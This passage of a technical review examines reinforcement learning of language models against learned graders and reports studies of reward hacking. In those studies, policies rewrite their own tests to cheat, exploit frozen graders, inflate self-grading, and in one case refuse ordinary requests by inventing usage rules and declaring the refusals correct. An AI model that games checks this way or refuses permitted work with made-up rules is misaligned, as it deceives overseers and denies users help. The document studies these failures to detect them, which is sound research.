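| 50 | 54% | 0.54 | 46% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.99 | 1% | 99% |

The policy has never solved the problem, yet the grader would still score 99% on a held-out test set from before training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) formally describes the same mechanism, in which the set of wrong answers that the grader accepts stays fixed while the policy changes how often it samples from that set. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar point about reward models, which can be accurate on their training data and still be inaccurate on the outputs of a policy optimised against them.

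GRPO can make a rare exploit spread quickly. In a group of 64 responses, the chance of at least one exploit is 47%. If exactly one response is an exploit, its advantage is 7.9, and each of the other 63 has an advantage of −0.13.

The direction of the error matters as much as its frequency. If the grader wrongly rejected 1% of outputs, its accuracy would also be 99%, but training would steer the policy away from those outputs and the error would become rarer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested graders that err towards acceptance by training a policy on each while an exact grader also scored every output. With one of these graders, the policy earned less true reward in every replication than a policy trained on the exact grader. With a second, true reward was lower still.

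In the example, the policy had no other way to earn a reward. On a problem it often solves, right answers and exploits both earn 1, so training favours neither. This suggests that the policy should learn exploits first on hard problems, unless the grader scores exploits above right answers.

In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returns both its solution and the file that tests the solution. It can therefore earn the reward by rewriting the test. To measure whether rewarded solutions are correct, the researchers also check them against the original problem, but they don't use that result in training.

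The models were first fine-tuned on about 15,600 examples from a stronger model, o4-mini, 1.2% of which showed it cheating when it could not find a solution. All the models began reinforcement learning with a cheating rate near zero, yet Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B ended above 96%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat. A rare exploit can therefore become a model's dominant behavior, but having an exploit available does not guarantee this. The test was a fixed program that the model could edit, not a learned grader.

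A more accurate grader helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a grader that agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of judgements with one that agreed on 92%. The policy trained on the weaker grader peaked at step 200, while the policy trained on the stronger one was still improving at the end of training. But the panel still rejected a non-trivial share of the improvements the stronger grader credited.

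But a grader's accuracy depends only on how it ranks outputs, while how well a policy learns from it also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning arbitrarily slow if its scores are too close together.

Co-training can correct the exploit, because the more the policy uses it, the more often it appears in the grader's new training examples. But this works only if the labels are right. If they come from a test with the same flaw, the grader learns to accept the exploit with confidence. Its loss then approaches 0 and the policy's reward approaches 1, even though every answer is wrong.

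### Where the comparison with GANs breaks down

Text is discrete, so a policy that generates it learns from the scores of the responses it sampled, whereas a GAN's generator learns from the discriminator's gradient. A grader can therefore still be useful when it gives every response a probability close to 1 of having come from the policy, as long as its scores differ within a group of responses.

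The argument about thin surfaces also changes, because a language model normally gives every possible response some probability, so its distribution overlaps with the reference's. For long responses, the overlap can still be tiny. If the two models differ by a KL divergence of 0.1 per token (a word or part of a word), the total over 500 tokens is 50. An imitation grader could then separate nearly all the responses, much as a discriminator separates good generated pictures from real ones.

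**The policy may need to do better than its demonstrations.** Suppose A is the right answer in the earlier example. A policy that gives A 95% of the time is better than the reference, which gives it 80% of the time, but the optimal imitation grader scores the wrong answer 1.56 higher than A. Imitation alone would return the policy to 80%.

Damani and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the discriminator's output D by a correctness check, so a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 no matter how human it looks. They also train the discriminator only on policy outputs that pass the check. On a bug-fixing task, this raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, while the discriminator alone did not improve it.

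The mean reward is then the share of outputs that pass, multiplied by the average D among those that pass. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 80% while that average falls from 0.50 to 0.31, the reward stays at about 0.25 despite the large gain in correctness. The absolute level of the score also matters again, even under GRPO, because failed outputs always get 0. If the score is log(D / (1 − D)), which is negative when D is below 0.5, a correct answer could earn less than a wrong one.

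**A KL penalty moves the endpoint.** Suppose an imitation policy maximises the optimal grader's score minus β·KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is a fixed reference model. With q = π, it is minimising KL(π‖τ) + β·KL(π‖π₀), and the best policy is proportional to

τ^(1/(1+β)) · π₀^(β/(1+β))

If π₀ is (0.2, 0.8) and β is 1, training ends at (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the starting model and the reference. The grader's loss there is 0.597, so the grader can still beat chance after the policy has finished learning. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, training ends at (0.78, 0.22), close to the reference. These figures assume raw scores, since GRPO's standardisation changes the balance between reward and penalty. Ho and Ermon's objective includes an optional bonus for random behaviour, which moves the endpoint similarly.

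The KL penalty also doesn't reliably prevent exploits. When Damani and colleagues trained models on *Countdown-Code* with correctness rewards alone, more than 96% of outputs cheated at every penalty strength they tried. They suggest that a cheating output can reuse most of the tokens the starting model would have produced, which keeps the KL divergence low.

### Which conclusions are derived and which are analogies

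The reward level cancels arithmetically in GRPO whatever the grader's quality. The density ratio, the formula for the mean reward and the shifted endpoint follow from the stated assumptions, but they describe an optimal grader. The conditions that made a Wasserstein critic's loss interpretable are a sensible starting point for checking how close a real grader is to optimal. The exploit table is exact for an invented case, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

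Policies and graders may cycle like the Dirac-GAN, or settle at points where one of them could still gain, but we can expect this only by analogy. The proofs concern generators that follow a discriminator's gradient in small, exact steps. A policy learns from a few sampled responses, usually with standardised rewards and limits on the size of each update, and any of these could suppress the cycles or make them worse. The analogy does suggest a test, which is to freeze the grader and keep training the policy while measuring quality independently, as Farnia and Ozdaglar did with their generators.

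## What have grader and reward curves shown in language-model co-training?

Most reinforcement learning with a learned grader freezes the grader before the policy starts training. Several recent papers compare this with co-training, and some also report a measure of quality that neither model trained on, so readers can check whether the training curves reflected real improvement.

### Frozen graders and co-trained graders

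In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models to solve mathematics problems. Their grader scores the policy's solution between 0 and 1, using the problem and a reference answer. They froze the grader in one set of runs and updated it at every step in the other, using pairs of solutions. Each pair contained a solution from the policy that had passed a rule-based checker and a rewrite of that solution in which an assistant model had introduced a wrong answer.

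With the frozen grader, the reward of the policy based on Qwen2.5-1.5B jumped to nearly 1 at around step 120, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, collapsed at the same time. Accuracy had risen from 54.6% before training to about 58%, but it ended at 29.7%. With the co-trained grader, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%, so the run with the higher reward produced the less accurate model.

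The pattern holds across five benchmarks and for both starting models. These are averages of the individual scores:

| Starting model | Before training | Rule-based checker as grader | Frozen grader | Co-trained grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.6 | 57.5 | 29.2 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.5 | 42.2 | 24.8 | 42.7 |

(*Cooper* gives 38.9 as the average for the frozen grader with Qwen, but the five scores in that row average 29.2.)

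Co-training beat the rule-based checker by only about half a point. The checker also chose the correct solutions used to update the grader, and in a separate test 96% of the solutions it accepted were right. Some of the benefit of co-training may therefore have come from reliable new labels rather than simply from continued changes to the grader.

The two graders had similar accuracy, even though the policy exploited the frozen one disastrously and apparently did not exploit the co-trained one. On VerifyBench, a fixed set of solutions with known labels, the frozen grader scored 89.4% and the co-trained one stayed near 89.7% throughout training. The reward of 0.5 also doesn't imply that half the solutions were right, because the pairwise loss used in the updates lets the overall level of the scores drift.

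*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* compares frozen and co-trained discriminators as graders for imitation. Its method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), trains a student model to imitate GPT-5-Chat. For the frozen version, the researchers fine-tuned the student on the teacher's responses, trained a discriminator to distinguish the student's responses from the teacher's, then froze the discriminator and used its score as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student began to exploit the frozen discriminator with responses of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's responses averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. With a co-trained discriminator, training stayed stable and the researchers saw no sign of reward hacking.

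Despite this stability, both co-trained students moved away from the teacher's response length. On the same test set, the student with 7 billion parameters averaged 414 tokens per response, up from 345 before training, and the student with 14 billion averaged 439, up from 322.

The researchers chose checkpoints by a score from GPT-4o, excluding those whose responses were too long. They neither used nor plotted the discriminator's loss. By the GPT-4o score, the larger student improved from 50.0 to 52.1, slightly above the teacher's 51.7. Choosing the checkpoint by the same score they report inflates the result slightly. But human raters also favored the co-trained student, preferring it more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time in almost every comparison.

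When the researchers paired a student of 3 billion parameters with a discriminator of 7 billion instead of 3 billion, the student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8. A bigger discriminator would normally reach a lower loss against the same student, so there is little reason to treat a low discriminator loss as a sign of a good run.

### A burst of cheating that training reversed

Damani and colleagues measured cheating directly in *Countdown-Code*, where a model can rewrite its own test. They trained on a proxy reward computed from the test file the model returns, computed a gold reward from the original file, and took the gap between the two as the cheating rate.

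All the policies started from a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on demonstrations, 10% of which contained cheating. With the proxy reward alone, the cheating rate stayed above 96%, with or without a KL penalty. When that reward was multiplied by the co-trained discriminator's score, the cheating rate rose at around step 30, then quickly fell, ending at about 1%. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to that of a policy trained on the gold reward.

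At step 30, a rising proxy reward could have meant that the policy was learning either arithmetic or how to cheat, and only the gold reward could show which.

Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as typical of the policy and scored it lower. Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose that half of the policy's passing outputs cheat, compared with 10% of the demonstrations, and that the discriminator's score depends only on whether an output cheats. An optimal discriminator then gives a cheating output 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and an honest one 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64, which is almost four times as high.

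The same arithmetic does not explain why cheating fell as low as 1%. When cheating is rarer in the policy's outputs than in the demonstrations, the optimal discriminator scores it higher than honest work, which should push the rate back up towards 10%. Perhaps the discriminator could detect some other difference between the policy's cheating and the demonstrators'. This success depended on mostly honest demonstrations, and Damani and colleagues do not expect the method to prevent reward hacking in every case.

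### Oscillating rewards

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) plots the rewards of both players in its method, RARO, which uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy answers questions. The critic sees the policy's answer next to an expert's and either tries to pick out the expert's or declares a tie. In the mathematics experiments, the critic earns 1 for a right choice and 0.55 for a tie, while the policy earns 1 for fooling the critic and 0.6 for a tie.

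Both rewards were stable during training on arithmetic puzzles and general mathematics problems, while accuracy improved. The accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 2.0% to 54.4% on the puzzles and from 29.6% to 41.3% on the mathematics problems.

On poetry, a larger model's rewards oscillated, and its score on validation prompts also oscillated but trended upward. GPT-5, acting as judge, chose the finished model's poem over the expert's in 25.0% of comparisons, up from 1.2% before training. The oscillation was therefore compatible with a successful run, although it made the choice of checkpoint more important. Cai and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best validation score and reported results on separate test prompts.

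Half of the critic's comparisons normally come from a buffer of past answers. When Cai and colleagues removed the buffer in another run, on the mathematics problems, the critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually collapsed into labeling every comparison a tie. Final accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 41.3% with the buffer. They think the policy was cycling through a set of tricks, returning to each one after the critic had forgotten it. If so, a policy and its grader can cycle much as the two networks in the Dirac-GAN do, and old examples help to break the cycle.

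Some oscillation comes from the discriminator's use of superficial features such as length. In a story-writing experiment, Damani and colleagues first gave their discriminator the full text of each story. It relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories varied widely in length during training. When the discriminator instead read short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, training became more stable and the policy received more reward from the judge that compared its stories with human ones. Damani and colleagues write that they reduced the instability of adversarial training through engineering but did not eliminate it.

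Like FID, an independent judge's overall score can fail to reflect a loss of variety. Damani and colleagues trained one policy only to win the training judge's comparisons, then evaluated its stories with a different, stronger judge. That policy won slightly more often than the co-trained policy, whose win rate had risen from 2% to 22%. But more than half of the higher-scoring policy's stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. The co-trained policy's stories were more varied and closer to the human ones.

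Accuracy can also fall for reasons other than the grader. When Cai and colleagues doubled the size of the model on the arithmetic puzzles, accuracy rose and then fell as training continued. The same thing happened to a policy trained with an exact checker and no critic, so adversarial instability is not needed to explain the decline.

### Does a steadier grader produce better answers?

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* tests a way to stabilize GAD's grader. Half of each grader batch comes from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons between teacher and student. These replace fresh comparisons, so the grader gets no extra training. The student still learns only from its newest responses.

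In one run of each method, the researchers checked the grader before each of 748 updates. They recorded how often it scored the teacher's response above one from the current student:

| Grader's accuracy on fresh responses | Standard GAD | With the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation across updates | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Lowest value | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Updates with accuracy below 0.5 | 6 | 1 |

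The students trained with the pool also gave better responses. The researchers tried two student models and had three language models judge the responses on four sets of chat prompts. Averaged over the prompt sets, the pool raised scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over standard GAD, depending on the student and the judge. The pool did better in all 24 comparisons, but these are not independent because they share prompts and reference answers.

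Steadier accuracy and better responses occurred together, but the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. The accuracy figures come from a single run of each method, and each grader was paired with a different student, so the steadier curve may reflect a steadier student rather than a steadier grader. Accuracy also fell below 0.5 in fewer than 1% of updates in each run.

The pool may also have helped by changing which responses the grader rewards. To check, the researchers had both finished graders score the same eight responses to each of 128 prompts. The two graders' rankings within each prompt had an average correlation of 0.80, so they mostly agreed but would not have trained a student in quite the same way. The researchers caution that this does not show that the changed rewards produced the gains. Separating the two explanations would require steadying the grader without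 changing its preferences, or the reverse.

Each grader recognised the teacher about nine times out of ten on average, so neither run came close to the ideal endpoint of 50%, even though both students had improved. The better student also faced the grader with the slightly higher accuracy. If the two graders were equally capable, the closer imitation should have been harder to tell from the teacher, and its grader's accuracy should have been lower.

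### Graders that give every answer the same verdict

A grader can stop distinguishing between answers. The critic in RARO normally reasons in writing before it decides. When Cai and colleagues removed this step, the critic declared a tie every time.

The reason is the reward rule, under which a critic that can't tell the two answers apart earns 0.5 on average by guessing and 0.55 by declaring a tie. It should therefore pick an answer only when it is more than 55% sure. If the critic always declares a tie, the policy earns 0.6 for every answer, so its reward curve is flat and it has nothing to learn from. Frequent ties don't by themselves show that a run is failing, though, since the critic in the successful run also settled at about 70% ties.

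A grader that approves everything makes the reward curve look much better. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow detailed instructions and had it grade its own responses. Another model first turned each prompt into a checklist, with items such as whether the response avoids a forbidden word. The model being trained then answered yes or no for each item, and the reward was the share of yes answers.

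Because the policy and the grader share their parameters, an update can raise the reward either by improving the responses or by making the model more likely to answer "yes" when it grades. Without safeguards, the measured reward rose while the model's score on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400.

Runs with separate, frozen graders help to locate the cause. When a frozen copy of the starting model graded the policy, the policy's IFEval score was still 73.8% after 200 steps. The copy's judgements were evidently too poor to teach the policy anything, but did no visible damage in that time. With the stronger GPT-OSS-20B as the frozen grader, the score reached 84.2% by step 500. So policies do not always exploit a frozen grader, at least not within 500 steps, and a grader that changes during training is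 not automatically safer.

Dash and colleagues then added safeguards to the shared model. They trained it as a grader on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses where repeated votes gave a clear verdict. They also penalised yes votes on responses that had failed part of the checklist. The best combination reached 77.0% on IFEval. But these runs lasted only 100 steps, a quarter as long as the run that collapsed, so they don't show whether the safeguards would hold for longer.

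*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite failure, a grader that rejects everything. The paper studies training without known answers. In an earlier method, TTRL, the model answers each problem many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every response that matches it earns a reward.

This reward can rise because the model is becoming more consistent in its mistakes. Suppose the model never solves a problem and 30% of its responses give the same wrong answer. The mean reward is 0.3, and 70% of the rewards are right, because the other wrong answers correctly earn nothing. If training raises the share of the common answer to 90%, the mean reward triples and only 10% of the rewards are right. In a TTRL run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of rewards that agreed with the true answers fell from about 95% to about 80%.

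Pan and colleagues wanted to catch such errors by having the same model also act as a verifier, which checks an answer and prompts a revision if it finds a mistake. In one baseline, which combined TTRL with an existing method of this kind, the verifier came to reject almost all answers, whether right or wrong. Accuracy after revision fell from about 0.45 to nearly zero, and accuracy on the first attempt then collapsed as well.

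Pan and colleagues could see this failure because they measured the verifier's accuracy separately on correct and wrong answers. Overall accuracy could have hidden it, because a verifier that rejects everything becomes more accurate as more of the answers are wrong.

The CoVerRL paper attributes the collapse to unbalanced training data. Answers that match the majority tend to resemble one another, while wrong answers vary more, so the verifier learned mainly what wrong answers look like. The paper's method uses equal numbers of majority and minority answers and did not collapse. But it also replaces PPO with GRPO, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing.

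In CoVerRL, the internal and independent measures largely agreed. During one run, the share of wrong answers that the verifier filtered out rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it discarded only about 5% of correct ones. Across three models, average accuracy after revision was 4.7 to 5.9 points higher than with TTRL. When Pan and colleagues stopped training the verifier, accuracy after revision on MATH500 was 64.6% instead of 71.9%.

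### What is missing from the evidence

The main comparisons in these seven papers use rewards, the grader's accuracy, response lengths or cheating rates rather than the grader's loss. Cai and colleagues come closest to using a loss, since their critic's reward serves as one and they show it alongside a validation score. These results therefore test the GAN lesson about rewards and grader accuracy more directly than the lesson about loss.

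The independent evaluations also vary in quality. Programs can check the results for mathematics problems, IFEval and the gold reward in *Countdown-Code*. For chat responses, poems and stories, the researchers relied mostly on other language models as judges, and the choice of judge can affect the score as much as the choice of training method. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, standard GAD improved the Qwen student by 0.6, 1.1 or 2.7 points, depending on the judge. All the policies were also small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

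Researchers rarely give a finished grader a difficult test. Pan and colleagues tested their verifiers on part of RewardBench, a public benchmark for graders, and the score of the verifier based on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 58.6 to 70.0. Cai and colleagues used their critic to choose among 16 answers from its own policy in a knockout tournament, which raised the smallest model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 41.6% to 53.6%. Both graders had clearly learned something about quality.

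Neither test trained a new policy against the finished grader. Such training would search for the grader's weaknesses, unlike a fixed benchmark or a set of 16 answers. McKinney and colleagues found that learned reward functions can fail when used to train a new policy, and *Cooper*'s frozen grader collapsed despite scoring 89.4% on its benchmark.

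## Which measurements should replace the training curves?

If you save copies of the policy and the grader during co-training, you can hold one still while you test the other. Five tests, most of them adapted from GAN research, cover the main ways in which co-training can go wrong:

| Test | Frozen | Trained | Data | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New grader | Current policy | A grader, from its original starting point | New policy outputs, with references or labels | The current grader misses faults |
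| 2. New policy | Current grader | A policy, from its original starting point | The run's training prompts | The grader rewards outputs that are no better |
| 3. Independent score | Both | Nothing | Held-out prompts | Whether outputs have improved |
| 4. Variety | Both | Nothing | Many outputs for held-out prompts | The policy has narrowed |
| 5. Cross-play | All saved copies | Nothing | Held-out prompts | The models are going round in circles |

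Tests 1 and 2 also take their final measurements on held-out prompts.

### A new grader for the frozen policy

The new grader should not start as a copy of the current one, because a copy would miss the same flaws. After training, both graders score the same held-out outputs.

Suppose the current imitation grader has a pairwise loss of 0.69, which is chance, and the new one reaches 0.45. The policy's outputs are still fairly easy to tell from the references, and at least 0.24 of the current grader's loss comes from the grader's weakness. The comparison is valid because both graders are evaluated on the same policy and data, which isn't true of two points on a training curve.

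For this test, a new correctness grader needs better labels than the run used, such as careful human checks of a few hundred outputs. Otherwise it learns the same mistakes. If it does no better than the current grader, the policy may still have faults that both miss. Repeating the test with a larger grader, or one built on a different model, reduces the chance of missing them.

### A new policy for the frozen grader

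Once the grader is frozen, its rewards have a fixed meaning again. If the new policy's reward rises but its independent score does not, the policy is exploiting a flaw in the grader. If both rise, training against the grader can still improve a policy. A rise in reward doesn't mean that the current policy's outputs are bad. Sidheekh and colleagues' GAN made convincing pictures even though its generator's loss could still fall.

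Game researchers measure such gains for every player. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, define the total as

NashConv(σ) = Σᵢ [ max over σᵢ′ of uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) ]

Here σ is the players' current strategies, σ₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies, and uᵢ is player i's average score. The term in brackets is what player i could gain by switching to its best response. NashConv is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, and in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it equals the duality gap. In two-player games, NashConv is also called exploitability, though some papers divide it by the number of players.

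In rock-paper-scissors, suppose one player always plays rock and the other chooses at random, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. The average score is 0, the same as at equilibrium, so match results alone would not reveal the first player's weakness. But the random player could gain a point per game by always playing paper, so NashConv is 1.

As with GANs, exact best responses are too hard to compute in large games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) therefore freeze one player and train a new one to beat it, which gives a lower bound on the frozen player's exploitability. This search found 93% of a trained agent's true exploitability in a small poker game, but only 69% in a version of Texas hold'em, even though the player there simply called every bet.

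In chess, the search beat a program saved early in its training but did not beat later versions. Timbers and colleagues think the new player, which started from random weights, never won a game against them and so had nothing to learn from. If so, the failed search is little evidence that the later versions were robust.

### How weak opponents beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo was the strongest public Go program in 2022, and far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against a frozen copy of it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. Its training used the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

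Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick with a rule and repeated the attack. Training the second adversary took 2,223 GPU days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. It won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, enough for superhuman play, and 72% of 50 games against KataGo with 10 million steps. Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so they beat KataGo by exploiting its weaknesses rather than by playing Go well.

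KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to the program's training. The old adversary almost stopped winning, but after another 1,155 GPU days of training it won 47% of games against the improved program with 4,096 search steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries:

| Defence | Program's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute, relative to the program's |
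|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Extra training positions, up to May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| The same, against a different adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| A different network design | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Tseng and colleagues estimate the original attack's compute at 10%, slightly below the earlier figure. The 467% figure is high because the program with the new design trained for only 563 GPU days, while the adversary's total includes all the training of the original adversary it started from.

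The nine rounds of attack and defence resemble co-training most closely. In each round, the program learned to beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary learned to beat the new program. By the end, the program usually beat every adversary it had trained against, but the 81% in the table is for an adversary that had never faced any of the intermediate programs.

Some of those intermediate programs had also seemed robust, because the adversaries trained against them won few games. The final adversary beat all of these programs, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

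Go always has a clear winner, and amateurs could show that the adversaries were weak players by beating them. With a language-model grader, the independent score has to show whether a model that the grader rates highly is actually weak.

### New policies against frozen language-model graders

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained graders to reproduce the 0-to-9 scores of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They then froze the graders and trained new policies against them. When the graders scored responses without reasoning first, most policies reached the maximum reward of 9. The scores gpt-oss-120b gave these policies rose and then fell. A larger grader delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

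The larger model's scores also rose with graders that reasoned before scoring, which seemed to solve the problem. But when the researchers read about 100 of one policy's outputs, they found that it consistently refused ordinary requests. It invented a usage rule that banned the request, then added a note saying that the refusal was correct.

The larger model's scores for the policies trained on reasoning graders rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A 500-step test would probably have missed the exploit.

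Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which exploits a search finds. They trained a small model on mathematics problems against seven frozen graders, while a hidden checker measured whether the answers were right. They tracked 14 known exploits, such as answering with a single bracket. An exploit can spread only if the policy tries it and the grader accepts it, so they calculated

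exposure = 256 × (share of responses that use the exploit) × (share of those that the grader accepts)

where 256 is the number of responses per training step. If 1% of responses use an exploit and the grader accepts 80% of them, the exposure is about 2 rewarded responses per step.

In the main experiment, no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. In all 12 runs where an exploit took hold, the one with the highest exposure did so first. The graders' accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than chance. Using a rule to block the winning exploit delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in another before a different exploit took over.

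The original model used these exploits in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even if a grader accepted them all, their combined exposure would be below 0.03. An exploit needed a few hundred rewarded responses to take hold, and at that exposure, accumulating 300 would take about 10,000 steps. It is therefore unsurprising that 300-step runs from the unmodified model found no exploits.

Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the exploits by fine-tuning the starting model on examples of them. Even then, none became common on easy problems, because the graders already accepted most responses there and GRPO gave an accepted exploit less of an advantage. Test 2 should therefore include hard prompts and more than one starting policy. If the test is for a known exploit, at least one of those policies should already use it occasionally.

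### The independent score

If the task has an exact checker, that is the best source for this score. For open-ended tasks, the usual substitute is a judge that was not used in training.

The evidence on how well strong judges resist exploitation is mixed. *RLSR* (2025) reports that policies quickly learned to fool small judges with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, while GPT-4o resisted. It suggests that judges may improve faster than the exploits, at least in formal reasoning. But in creative writing, GPT-4.1, which had no role in training the refusing policy, preferred that policy's responses to Gemini 2.0 Flash's in about 90% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues also rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the trick, and the model still failed to detect it. People should therefore read a sample of outputs from every checkpoint that matters, whatever its score.

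As with FID, choosing a checkpoint by its score inflates that score. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 60%, and each is tested on 500 problems. The typical error in a measured score is 2.2 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 20 scores would average about 64% by chance. A second set of problems, used only after the choice, gives a fairer estimate.

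### Variety

For their story-writing experiment, Damani and colleagues had a language model label 200 stories from each policy on 15 features, such as genre, pacing and tone. They then compared how often each label appeared in the policy's stories and in human ones, using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ · Σ |policy's share − human share|

With only two labels, "ominous" and "not ominous", the distance is 0.4 if 50% of a policy's stories and 10% of human stories are ominous. A second measure was how evenly each policy spread its stories across the labels. Neither measure depends on how a judge scores the stories.

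The same approach can reveal changes that a reward ignores. In one bug-fixing experiment, a policy rewarded only for passing tests became more accurate but rewrote whole functions, although it was instructed not to. The rewriting showed up in the number of words and symbols it changed, but not in its accuracy.

Less variety is sometimes an improvement, since a mathematics policy that stops making mistakes produces fewer different answers. For such tasks it is better to measure variety among correct solutions only.

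### Cross-play between saved copies

In test 5, every saved grader scores outputs from every saved policy. With 20 copies of each, this gives 400 pairs, as in the GAN tournaments. Score levels can drift between graders, so it is safer to count how often each grader scores one policy's response above another's on the same prompt.

Suppose the tenth grader learned to reject a trick that the ninth policy used. If the thirtieth grader again scores the ninth policy's outputs higher than those of a later policy with a better independent score, it has probably lost the ability to reject that trick. This comparison would directly test Cai and colleagues' suspicion that their policy was cycling through a set of tricks.

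A run without cycles can still be fragile. When Tseng and colleagues played all their saved Go programs and adversaries against each other, each side could generally beat the other's earlier versions, but the final program was still easy to exploit.

Graders from a separate run provide another check. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play laser tag in several runs that differed only in their random seed. Agents from the same run scored 30.4 points together on average, but agents from different runs scored 20.0, a loss of 34%. On the largest map, the loss was 72%. When the agents only had to collect apples, there was almost no loss. If a policy's own grader scores its latest outputs higher than its earlier ones but a grader from another run doesn't, the apparent progress may be specific to that pairing.

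It also helps to keep a fixed set of old outputs and score it with each new grader. These outputs can't improve, so if their average score rises as much as the reward curve, the curve's rise probably comes from a change in the grader.

### An invented example with four checkpoints

Imagine a co-training run on programming problems. A quick automatic test labels the policy's answers for the grader, and a slower, more careful test provides the independent score. At each checkpoint, the team also trains a new policy against the frozen grader. The best-response gain is the new policy's reward minus the current policy's. All the numbers are invented:

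| Step | Grader loss | Mean reward | Independent score | Best-response gain | New policy's independent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 48% | 0.41 | 22% |
| 200 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 57% | 0.30 | 35% |
| 300 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 63% | 0.05 | 64% |
| 400 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 41% | 0.12 | 20% |

The grader's loss is lowest and the reward highest at step 400, but that checkpoint has the worst independent score. Between steps 300 and 400, the policy learned to give wrong answers that pass the quick test, and the grader, trained on the test's wrong labels, learned to approve them.

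The best checkpoint is step 300, even though it has the highest grader loss. Its grader was also the hardest to exploit, since the new policy gained only 0.05 in reward and its answers were about as good as the current policy's. At steps 100 and 200, the new policies earned much more reward even though their answers were much worse.

The best-response gain can also mislead. It is smaller at step 400 than at step 100 because the current policy already earns most of the reward available for cheating. The low independent scores of both policies at step 400 show that the current policy is cheating.

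### Tests for common curve patterns

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation grader's loss at chance | The policy matches the references, or the grader is too weak to tell them apart | Train a new, larger grader against the frozen policy. If it beats chance on held-out prompts, the policy doesn't match |
| Grader's loss near zero | The grader has learned a real difference, has memorised its training examples, or sees almost only one kind of answer | Compute the loss on held-out prompts, and accuracy separately for right and wrong answers |
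| Reward rising | The policy is improving, is exploiting the grader, or the level of the scores has drifted | Compare with the independent score, and rescore the fixed set of old outputs |
| Loss and reward both flat | Training has settled, smoothing hides a cycle, or every response to a prompt gets the same reward | Check how much rewards differ within each prompt, then run cross-play and train a new policy against the frozen grader |
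| Loss or reward oscillating | The models are cycling through old tricks, or the policy is improving despite the swings | Run cross-play across at least one full swing, and plot the independent score over the same steps |

### Costs, and what the curves are still good for

Tests 3 to 5 need no training, so a team can run them often. Test 2 usually takes the most compute. Lyu and colleagues' main runs for their 1.5-billion-parameter policy took about five hours each on one graphics processor. Liu and colleagues trained policies of up to 8 billion parameters for 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours on 32 processors for the policy and another 32 for a reasoning grader, or about 7,700 processor-hours per run. Few teams could run that much training at every checkpoint, so it makes sense to save test 2 for checkpoints they intend to use or build on.

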